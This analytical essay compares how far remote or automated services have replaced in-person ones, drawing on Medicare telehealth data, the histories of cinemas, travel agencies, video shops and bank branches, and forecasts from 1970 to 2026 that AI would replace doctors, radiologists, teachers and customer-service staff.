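Distance still matters in remote care, even in mental health. *Mental Health Specialist Telemedicine Uptake and Patient Location* compared specialists by how fully they had moved online. Among those who had moved the most, the share of visits with patients living 20 or more miles away rose from 13.1 per cent in December 2018 to 18.2 per cent in December 2023. More than four in five of this group's visits were still with patients who lived within 20 miles, much as many online students live near their college.

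### New visits or old ones

Lee and colleagues tested whether telehealth adds to the total number of visits, using all traditional Medicare claims for people aged 65 and over from January 2019 to June 2024. The claims covered 60.5 million patients and 539 million office visits. If telehealth generated extra care, total visits should have grown most, or fallen least, in the specialties that used it most.

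The researchers used a difference-in-differences method to compare the change in total visits, remote and in person together, between the months before March 2020 and the period from January 2021. The low-telehealth specialties were the control group, because anything else that affected older patients' use of care should have affected those specialties too. The researchers also adjusted for differences between counties, such as patients' age and health.

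| Group | Visits per county per month, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12,588 | 10,831 | −14 per cent |
| Medium | 18,873 | 15,733 | −17 per cent |
| High | 3,264 | 2,682 | −18 per cent |

Total visits fell in every group, and slightly more where telehealth was common. The main statistical model estimates the extra fall in mental health at 9 per cent, but the visit counts in the table imply about 4 or 5 per cent. Neither figure suggests that telehealth increased the number of visits.

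Lee and colleagues conclude that remote visits largely replaced in-person ones. They attribute this to most doctors working fixed schedules, so each video call fills a slot that would otherwise have gone to an in-person visit. The evidence has gaps. The study leaves out Medicare Advantage, which covers about half of Medicare patients, and therapists whom patients pay directly. Specialties also differ in ways unrelated to video, including a shortage of mental health staff. Two earlier Medicare analyses found more total contact with clinicians in areas with high telehealth use, and another found a small increase in health systems that used it heavily.

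The result differs from Ashwood and colleagues' estimate that 88 per cent of remote consultations for coughs and colds were visits patients would not otherwise have made. Their patients had contacted a commercial service that offered a doctor at short notice, often for an illness that would have passed by itself, whereas most of the Medicare patients were probably seeing a doctor or therapist they would otherwise have visited. Whether a remote visit replaces a trip depends on who offers it as well as on what it involves.

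If nearly all the remote visits in Medicare replaced a trip, clinics have lost about 5 per cent of their visits, which is on the border between addition and partial substitution. In primary care the loss is at most 6 or 7 per cent. In mental health it is at most 43.8 per cent, which is partial substitution. Lee and colleagues' figures imply that in-person mental health visits fell by more than half, from about 3,260 per county per month to about 1,510. Part of that fall comes from the decline in all visits, which telehealth did not cause.

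### The virtual-care companies

Investors had expected a much larger shift. Babylon, a London company that offered video appointments and an AI symptom checker, listed its shares in New York in 2021 at a value of about $4 billion. It collapsed in 2023, and a buyer took over its British business for £500,000. Most of Babylon's revenue came from American contracts that paid it a fixed sum per patient. Babylon was responsible for the cost of those patients' care, including hospital treatment, and video appointments did not reduce that cost enough.

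The American company Teladoc, which had offered telephone consultations since the 2000s, announced in August 2020 that it would buy Livongo, a firm that helped people manage diabetes at home, for $18.5 billion. In 2022 Teladoc wrote off about $13 billion of its acquisitions' value, and by 2024 its shares had fallen more than 90% from their 2021 peak. The losses are mainly evidence that investors had overpaid, since a service can spread while the companies selling it lose money. Teladoc survived, and about two-fifths of its 2024 revenue came from BetterHelp, an online therapy service whose customers mostly paid for it themselves.

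## In-person services that did shrink: cinemas, travel agencies, bank branches and video shops

Babylon and Teladoc disappointed investors who had expected patients to stop going to clinics, but some other in-person services did shrink. American cinemas, travel agencies and video shops have each lost more than half their business since their peaks, and banks have cut more than two-fifths of their tellers. Leaving these cases out would make the base rate for replacement too low.

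### Cinemas after television

Cinemas sold recorded performances that were the same in every town, and most people had no other way to see them. According to the *Year book of motion pictures* (1948), a trade annual, Americans bought an estimated 90 million tickets a week in 1946, or about 33 per person that year.

Samuel Goldwyn, an independent Hollywood producer, predicted in 1949 that people would refuse to pay for poor films when they could stay at home and watch something no worse. He didn't say what share of their audience cinemas would lose, or when, so his forecast gets no score, but he was right about the direction. By the mid-1950s trade estimates put attendance at about 46 million a week, roughly half the 1946 figure. In 1971 cinemas sold 820.3 million tickets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Moviegoers speak up*, 82 per cent below the 4.7 billion that the yearbook's weekly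 figure implies for 1946. Another industry series starts at about 4.1 billion, which makes the fall 80 per cent.

Television did not cause all of the decline in cinema attendance, which had already dropped to about 60 million a week by 1950, when only 9 per cent of American households had a set. Macmillan's *Moving to the Suburbs*, a textbook chapter, attributes the decline partly to earlier marriage, which left fewer couples courting at the cinema, and partly to the rush to buy new houses outside the cities, where purchases rose from about 100,000 a year before the war to 1.7 million in 1950. Scoopy's *How many theatrical films does the average American go to*, a page on a personal website, adds that a strict censorship code stopped the studios from offering anything much bolder than television did.

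The effect of television is easiest to see in 1951, when some cities had television and others did not because the government had stopped licensing new stations. The broadcasting historian Erik Barnouw reported that cinema attendance fell by 20 to 40 per cent in cities with television and held steady or rose elsewhere. If other changes alone would have left attendance at its 1950 level, television had taken 74 per cent of ticket sales by 1971, which is majority substitution.

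Cinemas then won back some of their audience. Ticket sales rose from 1.03 billion in 1975 to 1.34 billion in 1996, according to official figures in Infoplease's *Movie Theater Attendance*. They peaked at about 1.6 billion in 2002 and had fallen to 1.2 billion by 2019, before the pandemic closed most cinemas for months. In 2025 cinemas sold 769.2 million tickets, according to No Film School's *New Data Reveals Who's Actually Going to the Movies in 2026* (2026), or a little over two per person.

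Going to the cinema is still common, but few people now go every week. DeSilver and Jackson (2026), in *As the Academy Awards approach, a look at moviegoing habits*, report that 53 per cent of Americans had seen a film in a cinema in the past year. Older comparisons often count tickets as people. ArtsJournal's *The Decline Of The Movie Audience Over Many Decades* quotes a claim that 90 million Americans, 65 per cent of the population, went to the cinema in an average week in 1948. The 90 million were tickets, so anyone who went twice in a week was counted twice.

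### The forecast that television would fail

Collections of bad predictions often quote Darryl Zanuck, head of production at Twentieth Century-Fox. He supposedly said in 1946 that television would not hold any market it captured for more than six months, because people would tire of "staring at a plywood box every night". Terra Media's *Quotes Z* lists the remark with the note "source unknown". Gold's *Predictions make fools of us all* and Mental Floss's *Inaccurate early predictions about television* repeat it without citing a source from 1946. Zanuck may have said it, but this evidence is too weak to count it as his forecast. By 1953 his studio was promoting CinemaScope, a very wide picture, as something a television set could not match.

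Other people also underestimated television. Mental Floss quotes Dyson Carter, who wrote in an Ontario newspaper in August 1945 that films in the living room would be interesting for a while but even one show a night was too much. By 1950 the average American household with a television had it on for more than four hours a day. Fortune's *TV's Time of Trouble* (1951) called further growth in set ownership "more a dogma than a probability". About a quarter of American households had a set that year, and nearly nine in ten had one by 1960.

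### Travel agencies after online booking

Most customers went to a travel agency for a standard transaction. The agent looked up flights on a terminal connected to the airlines' reservation computers and printed a ticket. The ticket cost the customer no more than it would have from the airline, which paid the agent a commission, usually 10 per cent.

By the start of 1995, forecasts that people would book their own travel over the internet were common. Clifford Stoll, the sceptic about home working, mocked them in Newsweek that February, listing ordering airline tickets over the network among the promises he did not believe. Travelocity and Expedia began selling tickets to the public online in 1996.

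In February 1995, Delta Air Lines capped its commission at $50 for a domestic return ticket, and other large airlines followed. An agent who sold an $800 ticket now earned $50 instead of $80. The airlines cut the rate again in the late 1990s, and by 2002 the large ones had stopped paying a basic commission. Online sales made these cuts easier, since the airlines no longer needed an agent to reach every customer. The attacks of September 2001 also reduced demand for flights, so the internet was not the only cause of the agencies' losses.

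The United States had about 33,000 travel agency offices in the mid-1990s, and around half had closed by the end of the 2000s. The number of employed travel agents fell from about 124,000 in 2000 to about 65,000 in 2014. The remaining agents mostly sold cruises, group tours, business travel and complicated trips, and many worked from home. Most people now book simple flights online rather than through an agent.

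### Video shops

Video shops rented out recorded films for a night or two. In 1993 American cable and telephone companies were promising to send films on demand over their lines, and investors worried about the effect on Blockbuster, the largest chain. Time Warner began a trial of such a service in Orlando, Florida, in December 1994. The equipment cost far too much for ordinary households, and the company ended the trial in 1997.

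Blockbuster peaked in 2004 with more than 9,000 shops worldwide, so a forecast in 1993 that video shops would be gone within ten years would have been wrong. The company filed for bankruptcy in September 2010, and its owner closed the last company-owned American shops in January 2014. One licensed shop in Bend, Oregon, still trades under the name and attracts tourists. Employment in American video rental has fallen by more than 90% since its peak around 2000. Video shops count as eliminated because they survive only as a relic.

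Video shops first lost customers to other ways of renting discs, before streaming. Netflix began renting discs by post in 1998 and added streaming only in 2007, while Redbox rented discs for a dollar a night from machines outside supermarkets. Blockbuster also carried heavy debts after paying its shareholders about $900 million when it separated from its parent company in 2004. Its chief executive, Jim Keyes, said in 2008 that neither Redbox nor Netflix was "on the radar screen" as competition. The company filed for bankruptcy less than two years later.

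### Cash machines and bank tellers

Bank tellers spent most of the day cashing cheques, taking deposits and paying out notes. *ATMs didn't reduce tellers, but today's tech will*, a post by the banking software company MX, cites a 1973 New York Times article for the forecast that cash machines would replace up to 75 per cent of tellers. The post does not say when this would happen, so the forecast cannot be scored as right or wrong.

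The number of bank tellers rose for more than three decades while cash machines spread. *Automated Teller Machine*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, gives just under 300,000 tellers in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010, and the number had reached about 608,000 in 2006. *Tellers, toil and technology* (Bessen, 2015) explains that cash machines cut the number of tellers the average urban branch needed from 20 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to win customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent.

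Suppose a branch pays each teller $30,000 a year and spends $500,000 a year on everything else. If cash machines let it cut its tellers from 20 to 13, its annual cost falls from $1.1 million to $890,000. The bank could then profitably open a branch in a suburb that would bring in $1 million a year.

Bessen's figures show why most of the jobs survived, but not why their number grew. If each branch had 13/20 as many tellers and there were 1.43 times as many branches, the total number of tellers fell by 7 per cent. Banks would have needed 54 per cent more urban branches to keep the number level, so the growth must have come from elsewhere, such as smaller towns or credit unions. In the 1980s and 1990s the states and then Congress also removed many limits on where banks could open branches, so some of the new branches would probably have opened even if there had been no cash machines.

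### Half of all branches

In August 1995 The Spokesman-Review's *Electronic Banking Will Zap Branches* reported a forecast by Deloitte & Touche, which sold advice to banks, that up to 450,000 American bank jobs would disappear in five years and half of all branches in ten. According to American Banker's *Deregulation, Automation Will Halve Retail Branches Within Decade*, the firm gave as causes deregulation and "digital money", by which it meant telephone banking, cash machines and magnetic-stripe cards.

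American Banker's *50% Fewer Branches?* collected reactions to a forecast that the number of bank branches would fall by half. Andersen Consulting, a rival of the forecaster, had predicted in 1991 that a fifth of branches would close by 2000, and a 1994 industry study had also predicted a fall of a fifth. One analyst thought the decline might approach half. A lawyer doubted that politicians would let banks close so many branches in poor neighbourhoods. The American Bankers Association considered half too ambitious and expected branches to move into supermarkets and other shops.

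All the numerical forecasts were wrong about the direction of change. Retail Banker International counts 80,992 American bank branches in 1995, 85,473 in 2000 and 99,549 in June 2009. Half the 1995 number would have been about 40,500. Commercial banks employed slightly more people in 2000 than in 1995.

Deloitte wrongly assumed that branches would close as transactions moved elsewhere. It relied on an estimate that the share of customers' transactions carried out in branches would fall from 40 per cent in 1993 to 23 per cent in 2000. Most transactions were therefore taking place outside branches before Deloitte made its forecast, yet the number of branches kept growing because banks still wanted them for opening accounts, selling loans and attracting deposits.

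### The fall after 2009

Customers had to travel to a cash machine, which was often in the wall of a branch. From about 2010, American banks let customers deposit a cheque without travelling, by photographing it with a smartphone. People could already check a balance or pay a bill at home.

The 2012 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* page counted 560,000 tellers in 2010 and projected 7,300 more by 2020, but the number fell well below half a million. The August 2026 edition counts 339,200 in 2025, which is 44 per cent fewer than in 2006 but still more than in 1970. It projects 294,500 in 2035 and attributes the decline partly to mobile cheque deposits and to video kiosks that let one teller serve customers at several branches.

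Bank branches have declined more slowly than tellers. Finextra's *Branches hold strong in face of digital onslaught* reported 94,725 offices in June 2014, 4.8 per cent below the peak. The FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits, counted just over 76,000 in June 2025, 24 per cent below the peak and about 6 per cent below the 1995 count. Because the population has grown, the number of branches per person has fallen further, from about 32 per 100,000 people in 2009 to 22 in 2025.

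Forecasters who expected bank branches to close faster were wrong again. In the early 2010s the research firm Celent expected 30 to 40 per cent of branches to close within ten years and compared banks with Blockbuster, Retail Banker International reported. According to farmdoc daily, a University of Illinois publication, the number of commercial bank branches fell 15 per cent, from 81,809 in 2008 to 69,684 in 2023. Analysts at the bank Citi wrote around 2016 that the number "could shrink by a third within the decade", in the words of The Citizen's *Say bye to your local bank branch as technology changes*. Because they wrote only that it "could", their forecast can't be marked right or wrong, but the number has fallen by about a fifth since then.

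The number of bank branches has grown a little recently, almost entirely because banks are closing fewer. After the pandemic began, they closed more than 200 a month. *After 15 years of bank closures, new branches are having a resurgence* (2026), by NCRC, a coalition that campaigns for fair lending, counted 74,511 full-service branches at the end of March 2026. It found that banks had opened 267 branches in three months and closed 217. NCRC's *Bank branch trends for 2026 (2nd quarter)* (2026) found 261 openings and 248 closures in the next quarter, the third net gain in a row. Florida and Texas gained the most branches, and the New York area lost the most.

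Branches inside supermarkets and other shops, which the American Bankers Association had expected to spread, are disappearing even where the number of other branches is growing. Banks opened 19 of them and closed 96 in the five quarters to June 2026. NCRC attributes the decline to people using their phones for the quick transactions they once made in these branches.

Technology has replaced the bank branch for most routine transactions in the United States. By 2021, about two-thirds of American households with bank accounts mainly used a phone or computer to access them, and about one in seven mainly used a teller. But technology explains at most part of the fall in the number of branches, because banks also closed branches after mergers and after the 2008 financial crisis.

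### How long the halving took

| Service | First confident forecast found | When it halved | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema attendance | 1949 | Mid-1950s | About half a decade |
| Travel agents' jobs | By 1995 | About 2014 | About two decades |
| Blockbuster's shops | About 1993 | 2011 | Nearly two decades |
| Bank tellers' jobs | 1973 | Not yet; about 2033 on official projections | About six decades |
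| Bank branches | 1995 | Not yet; 24 per cent below the peak | More than three decades so far |

The gaps are minimums, because some earlier forecasts may have been forgotten. Film companies had worried about television since the 1930s, and counting from 1935 would lengthen the gap for cinemas from about five years to about two decades.

Correct forecasts are easily forgotten because, once they come true, they sound like descriptions of ordinary life. People still quote Stoll's 1995 column as a famous mistake, but few could name anyone who made the promises he mocked. Many lists of mistaken forecasts include the doubtful Zanuck quotation, but Goldwyn's forecast does not belong in them because it was correct.

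In 1992, Michael Gaard of Andersen Consulting correctly predicted in the Minneapolis Fed's *Banking 2000* that people would be able to bank, shop and do research from home by 2000. He expected them to do it by telephone and television, because he thought computers were too expensive or intimidating for many customers. Quoting only the part about television would make his whole forecast look wrong.

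## Forecasts that AI would replace doctors, teachers and other service workers, 1970 to 2026

Post, film, television and video calls let teachers and doctors reach people elsewhere, but a person still had to do the work. Since 1970, other forecasters have expected computers to do it instead.

### Schwartz, Maxmen and the doctor's mind

William Schwartz, a professor of medicine, looked ahead to 2000 in *Medicine and the Computer* (New England Journal of Medicine, 1970). He expected computers to have their main effect by "augmenting and, in some cases, largely replacing the intellectual functions of the physician". According to *AI for the M.D* (Szolovits, 2019), he hoped that medical schools would then teach more about the social and psychological side of health and attract students interested in people's behaviour.

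Schwartz expected patients to go on seeing doctors and did not say how much of doctors' thinking computers would replace, so he was not forecasting displacement. His forecast about the use of computers was wrong, because few doctors in 2000 consulted a program about a difficult diagnosis. Szolovits, a computer scientist who had worked with Schwartz, concluded in 2019 that the dream was still mostly unrealized.

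The two men had already checked the forecast a little over halfway to its due date. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, found that few programs, if any, were advising doctors. They described three kinds of program and the weakness of each.

- Rule-based programs such as MYCIN, which dealt with infections, worked through chains of "if" and "then" statements. Similar programs did well at finding faults in telephone lines, where a missed fault did little harm. In medicine there were too many rules, and each new one could upset the others.
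- Matching programs such as INTERNIST compared a patient's symptoms with stored profiles of diseases. They could not follow an illness as it changed or recognise one disease that was disguising another.
- Newer programs reasoned about causes, as experts do, but were too slow to be practical.

Schwartz and his colleagues still thought that programs able to "greatly assist the physician" might exist by 2000, but were very unlikely to exist much earlier. They summarised the 1970 forecast as saying that the computer would extend the doctor's intellect, and left out the part about replacing it.

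Programs can now do what Schwartz wanted. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori and colleagues (2025) tested a Microsoft system on hard teaching cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. At its most accurate setting, the system solved 85.5 per cent of them. Twenty-one experienced doctors averaged 20 per cent, although they had to work without reference books or colleagues.

Jerrold Maxmen, a physician, went much further than Schwartz in his 1976 book *The Post-Physician Era*. According to *On the Prospects for a (Deep) Learning Health Care System* (2018), he predicted that paramedics and computers would provide health care in the twenty-first century. The predicted date comes from McConnell's *A 20–20 Vision* (1983), a lecture to hospital pharmacists. McConnell first says that doctors would be virtually extinct in another 50 years, which could mean 2026 (counting from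 the book) or 2033 (counting from the lecture), and then that Maxmen expected all doctors to be obsolete by about 2023.

Maxmen's forecast that doctors would be eliminated was wrong. The United States had about 400,000 doctors when he wrote and now has more than a million. Even if the forecast was for 2033, nobody could train enough paramedics, or persuade enough patients to accept the change, in the seven years that remain.

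McConnell used Maxmen's book to predict what medicine would be like in about 2023. He correctly expected patients to talk to doctors by video and send heart readings from home. He also expected computers to make every diagnosis and interpret X-rays "without the physician even entering the picture".

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who then worked at Google and later won a Nobel Prize for his research on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now," referring to the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, remembers that nobody on stage objected. Hinton said it was "just completely obvious that within five years deep learning" would do better than radiologists, and added, "It might be 10 years", according to a 2024 New Republic essay by a trainee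 radiologist. Deep learning is the method of training large neural networks on examples.

Gans distinguishes the prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images from the advice to stop training radiologists. A machine can outperform radiologists at reading scans without replacing them, so the prediction alone is not a forecast of replacement. The advice makes sense only if hospitals would soon need few new radiologists. Together they amount to a forecast that AI would replace most radiologists by 2026 at the latest, which was wrong.

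According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models in its radiology department. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that the number of radiologists at the clinic rose from about 260 in 2016 to over 400.

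Hospitals are also training more radiologists. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) counted 1,478 training posts this year, 5 per cent more than in 2025, though fewer people applied. Applicants still filled nearly all the posts that began straight after medical school, including 148 of the 156 in diagnostic radiology, according to AuntMinnie (2026). The New Republic's essayist knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. A medical graduate needs six or seven more years to qualify as a specialist radiologist. If hospitals had admitted no trainees from 2017, they would by now be missing about four years of new radiologists during a shortage.

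Commentators sometimes cite the wrong shortage as evidence against Hinton's forecast. The headline of *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) pairs his advice with a shortage of 600 "imaging techs" in the San Francisco Bay Area. Imaging techs are the technologists who operate the scanners, and his forecast was not about them.

Hinton was more accurate about what software could do. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such products answer one question about one type of image. Mousa, as summarised by Gans, writes that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, writes that some systems now also draft preliminary interpretations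 or suggest diagnoses.

Hinton has revised the forecast several times since 2016. In 2023 he said deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, which moved the date to between 2033 and 2038. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that AI was making radiologists more efficient. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he has also said he was wrong by about a factor of three, which would extend his original five years to fifteen and move the date to 2031.

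In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton called his forecast "a bad prediction". He said it was wrong because hospitals order more scans when AI makes them cheaper to read, and because he had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he gave no date and said he did not know whether there would be fewer radiologists.

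Hinton's two reasons work together. Gans reports that diagnosis takes up about a third of radiologists' time. If AI did all of it and the number of scans stayed the same, hospitals would need a third fewer radiologists. But if the rest of the work grows in step with the number of scans, 50 per cent more scans would use up all the time saved (1.5 times two-thirds of the old work is the old total). Hospitals also cannot yet hand over the reading completely, because Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and Medicare pay only if a licensed physician makes the final reading.

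Two doctors, Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel, similarly predicted in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2016 that machine learning would displace much of the work of radiologists and of pathologists, who examine tissue. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Primary Care* quotes their timetable as "years, not decades". Read generously, that could mean just under twenty years, so the forecast is not yet due. "Much" of the work may also mean less than half.

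### The forecasts now running

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, of the University of Oxford, estimated in 2013 that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation over "perhaps a decade or two". They put the risk at 98 per cent for bank tellers and below 1 per cent for doctors and primary school teachers. The 47 per cent was an estimate of what computers would be able to do, so it cannot be scored against actual job losses, though many newspapers reported it as a forecast of them.

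Anthony Seldon, then head of the University of Buckingham in England, predicted in September 2017 that within ten years intelligent machines would take over the teaching of academic subjects. Teachers would stay in the classroom to keep order and help when necessary. Machines would do most of the teaching, but pupils would still go to school.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made the best-known current forecast on an American television comedy show in February 2025. The headline of NBC DFW's *Bill Gates* was that AI would replace many doctors and teachers within ten years, but Gates's own words were less definite. According to SlashGear's *You've Been Warned*, he expected "great medical advice, great tutoring" to become free and commonplace over the next decade, and mentioned the shortage of doctors as a problem this would solve. Free advice for people who cannot find a doctor would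 add to existing care. But he also forecast displacement, saying that humans would not be needed "for most things". The expert tutor he described resembles the one Suppes forecast in 1966.

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent in one to five years. The earliest of those dates passed in May 2026 and the last is May 2030. Because he said "could", the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong. He repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay, but by May 2026 he was also arguing that AI may expand some kinds of work.

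Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of people who work at a computer, such as lawyers and accountants, within 12 to 18 months. The research firm Gartner predicted in March 2025 that AI would resolve 80 per cent of common customer service issues without human help by 2029. In the June 2026 interview, Hinton said of call centres, "AI will replace all of them."

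| Forecaster | Claim | Due date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obermeyer and Emanuel, 2016 | AI displaces much of radiologists' and pathologists' work | 2036 at the latest | Not yet due |
| Seldon, 2017 | Machines take over academic teaching | September 2027 | Not yet due |
| Gates, 2025 | Humans not needed for most things | February 2035 | Not yet due |
| Gartner, 2025 | AI resolves 80 per cent of common customer service issues | 2029 | Not yet due |
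| Amodei, 2025 | Half of entry-level office jobs could go | May 2030 | Not yet due, and no score because of "could" |
| Suleyman, 2026 | Most computer-based professional tasks automated | August 2027 | Not yet due |
| Hinton, 2026 | AI replaces all call-centre staff | None | Undated, and untrue so far |

Apart from the doctors and Seldon, most of these forecasters had a stake in AI. Gates co-founded a company that sells it, Amodei and Suleyman run businesses that develop it, and Gartner sells advice to companies that buy it. Hinton has left Google and now spends much of his time warning about AI's dangers.

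Surveys of AI researchers tend to cover what machines will be able to do, not whether they will replace service workers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2116 machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt the machines. AI has advanced so quickly since then that the forecast is probably out of date, but an earlier date would still be of little help in predicting how many clinics or schools would close. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about use, and their median forecast was that people would use generative AI in 18 per cent of American working hours in 2030.

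### Tutors in schools and colleges

Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported conflicting results in 2026. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Google DeepMind (2026) tested Google's Gemini tutor in teacher-led lessons. After eight weeks, mathematics scores had risen by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically gain in a year and enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Stronger pupils gained most. Google was testing its own product, though random assignment limits how much that could distort the result.

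*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 Tennessee middle schools that used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises. Pupils with access to the site's AI tutor seldom opened it, and they made small gains, about the same as pupils who used the site without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) involved 30 instructors at an American university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 36th percentile.

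The results vary much like those of the programmed textbooks of the 1960s. The tutors in these trials supplemented ordinary classes taught by teachers, so even the Sierra Leone gain is evidence for tutors as a classroom tool, like Suppes's arithmetic drills, and not for a school without teachers.

Alpha School, a small chain of American private schools, comes closer to what Seldon described. Its pupils do their academic work on adaptive software in about two hours a day, and the school calls its adults guides instead of teachers. Software has largely replaced lessons there, but the children still spend the day at school with other children and paid adults. Tuition is tens of thousands of dollars a year. Teachers still teach nearly all American children, and more than three million work in public schools.

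### Prescriptions without a doctor

In medicine, AI has begun to take over prescribing, which no earlier technology had the legal power to do. In January 2026 Utah started to let software from Doctronic renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions. Since 5 October, AI from a second company, Nolla Health, has also been allowed to issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

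The state lets Nolla's system choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a sample each week.

If the acne pilot works, patients will not need an appointment for acne, and some visits will disappear. Renewals are a weaker example of replacement, because many patients already renewed prescriptions by telephone or message, so the software saves the doctor time but does not save those patients a trip. Neither pilot has produced a count of the visits it replaced, and the state has about 1 per cent of the American population, so the two pilots could not yet affect the national total.

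Far more people use general-purpose chatbots for medical advice. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people asked ChatGPT health questions every week. By that measure, Gates's forecast that medical advice would become free and commonplace is already close to true. It is unknown how many of them would otherwise have gone to a doctor. Some ask before an appointment, some ask instead of making one, and some book an appointment because of the answer. The same question arose about remote consultations with human doctors.

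### Customer service and the Klarna reversal

Call centres show what happens when companies try to use AI to replace people who deliver a service mainly by talking. They are not in-person institutions, though, because staff and customers are already in different places.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. The company said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and that customers now resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of eleven. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

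Klarna kept using its AI assistant after the policy change, which newspapers called a reversal and many still cite as proof that AI cannot do the job. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the change. Under the scoring rule, this is majority substitution at one company, with people kept for the customers who want them.

Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that AI had let him cut his support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells AI agents to other companies, so he had a reason to advertise the cut. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia dropped its plan to replace 45 customer service workers with a voice bot and apologised to them, after their union pointed out that the number of calls was rising.

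Hinton argues that demand for customer service rises little when it becomes cheaper. Hospitals order more scans when scans are cheaper, but nobody wants to complain about a bill more often. His interviewer replied that when AI answers the simple questions, staff spend longer on the difficult calls, which are worth more to the company. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support agents who received an assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained most. If the number of problems stays the same, a company with that gain needs 13 per cent fewer agents (1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87). The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected a smaller fall in the number of customer service representatives nationally, of about 5 per cent from 2.8 million in the decade to 2034.

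### Talk therapy and translation

Psychotherapy consists of conversation, so it should be among the easiest parts of medicine for AI to take over. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, users' symptoms of depression had fallen by 51 per cent on average. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so the trial shows that Therabot was better than no treatment, but not whether it was as good as a therapist. Researchers monitored the conversations in case someone was in danger.

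Young people already use ordinary chatbots in this way. McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 13 per cent had asked generative AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Most of them probably would not have seen a therapist that day, so chatbots seem to be adding to therapy more than replacing it, although the researchers did not ask what respondents would have done otherwise. Governments have started to restrict AI therapy. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering it and barred licensed therapists from letting AI treat their clients.

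Translators have lost more. They mostly work alone and deliver a text, so customers can compare their work directly with a machine's. In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared American local labour markets by their use of Google Translate. Translator employment grew more slowly where use was higher, and they estimate that the United States would otherwise have added about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023. The total number of translators did not fall over that period, so the total alone does not show the effect.

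Better software has since affected translators' pay as well. In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers and translators, 36 per cent of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43 per cent said it had reduced the value of their income. People who have lost work are more likely to answer such a survey, so these shares may be too high.

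### What has happened to jobs

Most researchers have so far found little loss of employment across whole economies. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI should affect, including teachers, customer support staff and office clerks. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, its users' earnings and hours were no different from those of similar non-users, and the data ruled out an average effect of more than about 1 per cent. But the records end in 2024, when the models were much weaker than they are now.

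Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found a larger effect among young workers. They used records from ADP, which runs the payroll for millions of American workers. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. Young people's employment kept growing in hands-on work, such as care in patients' homes.

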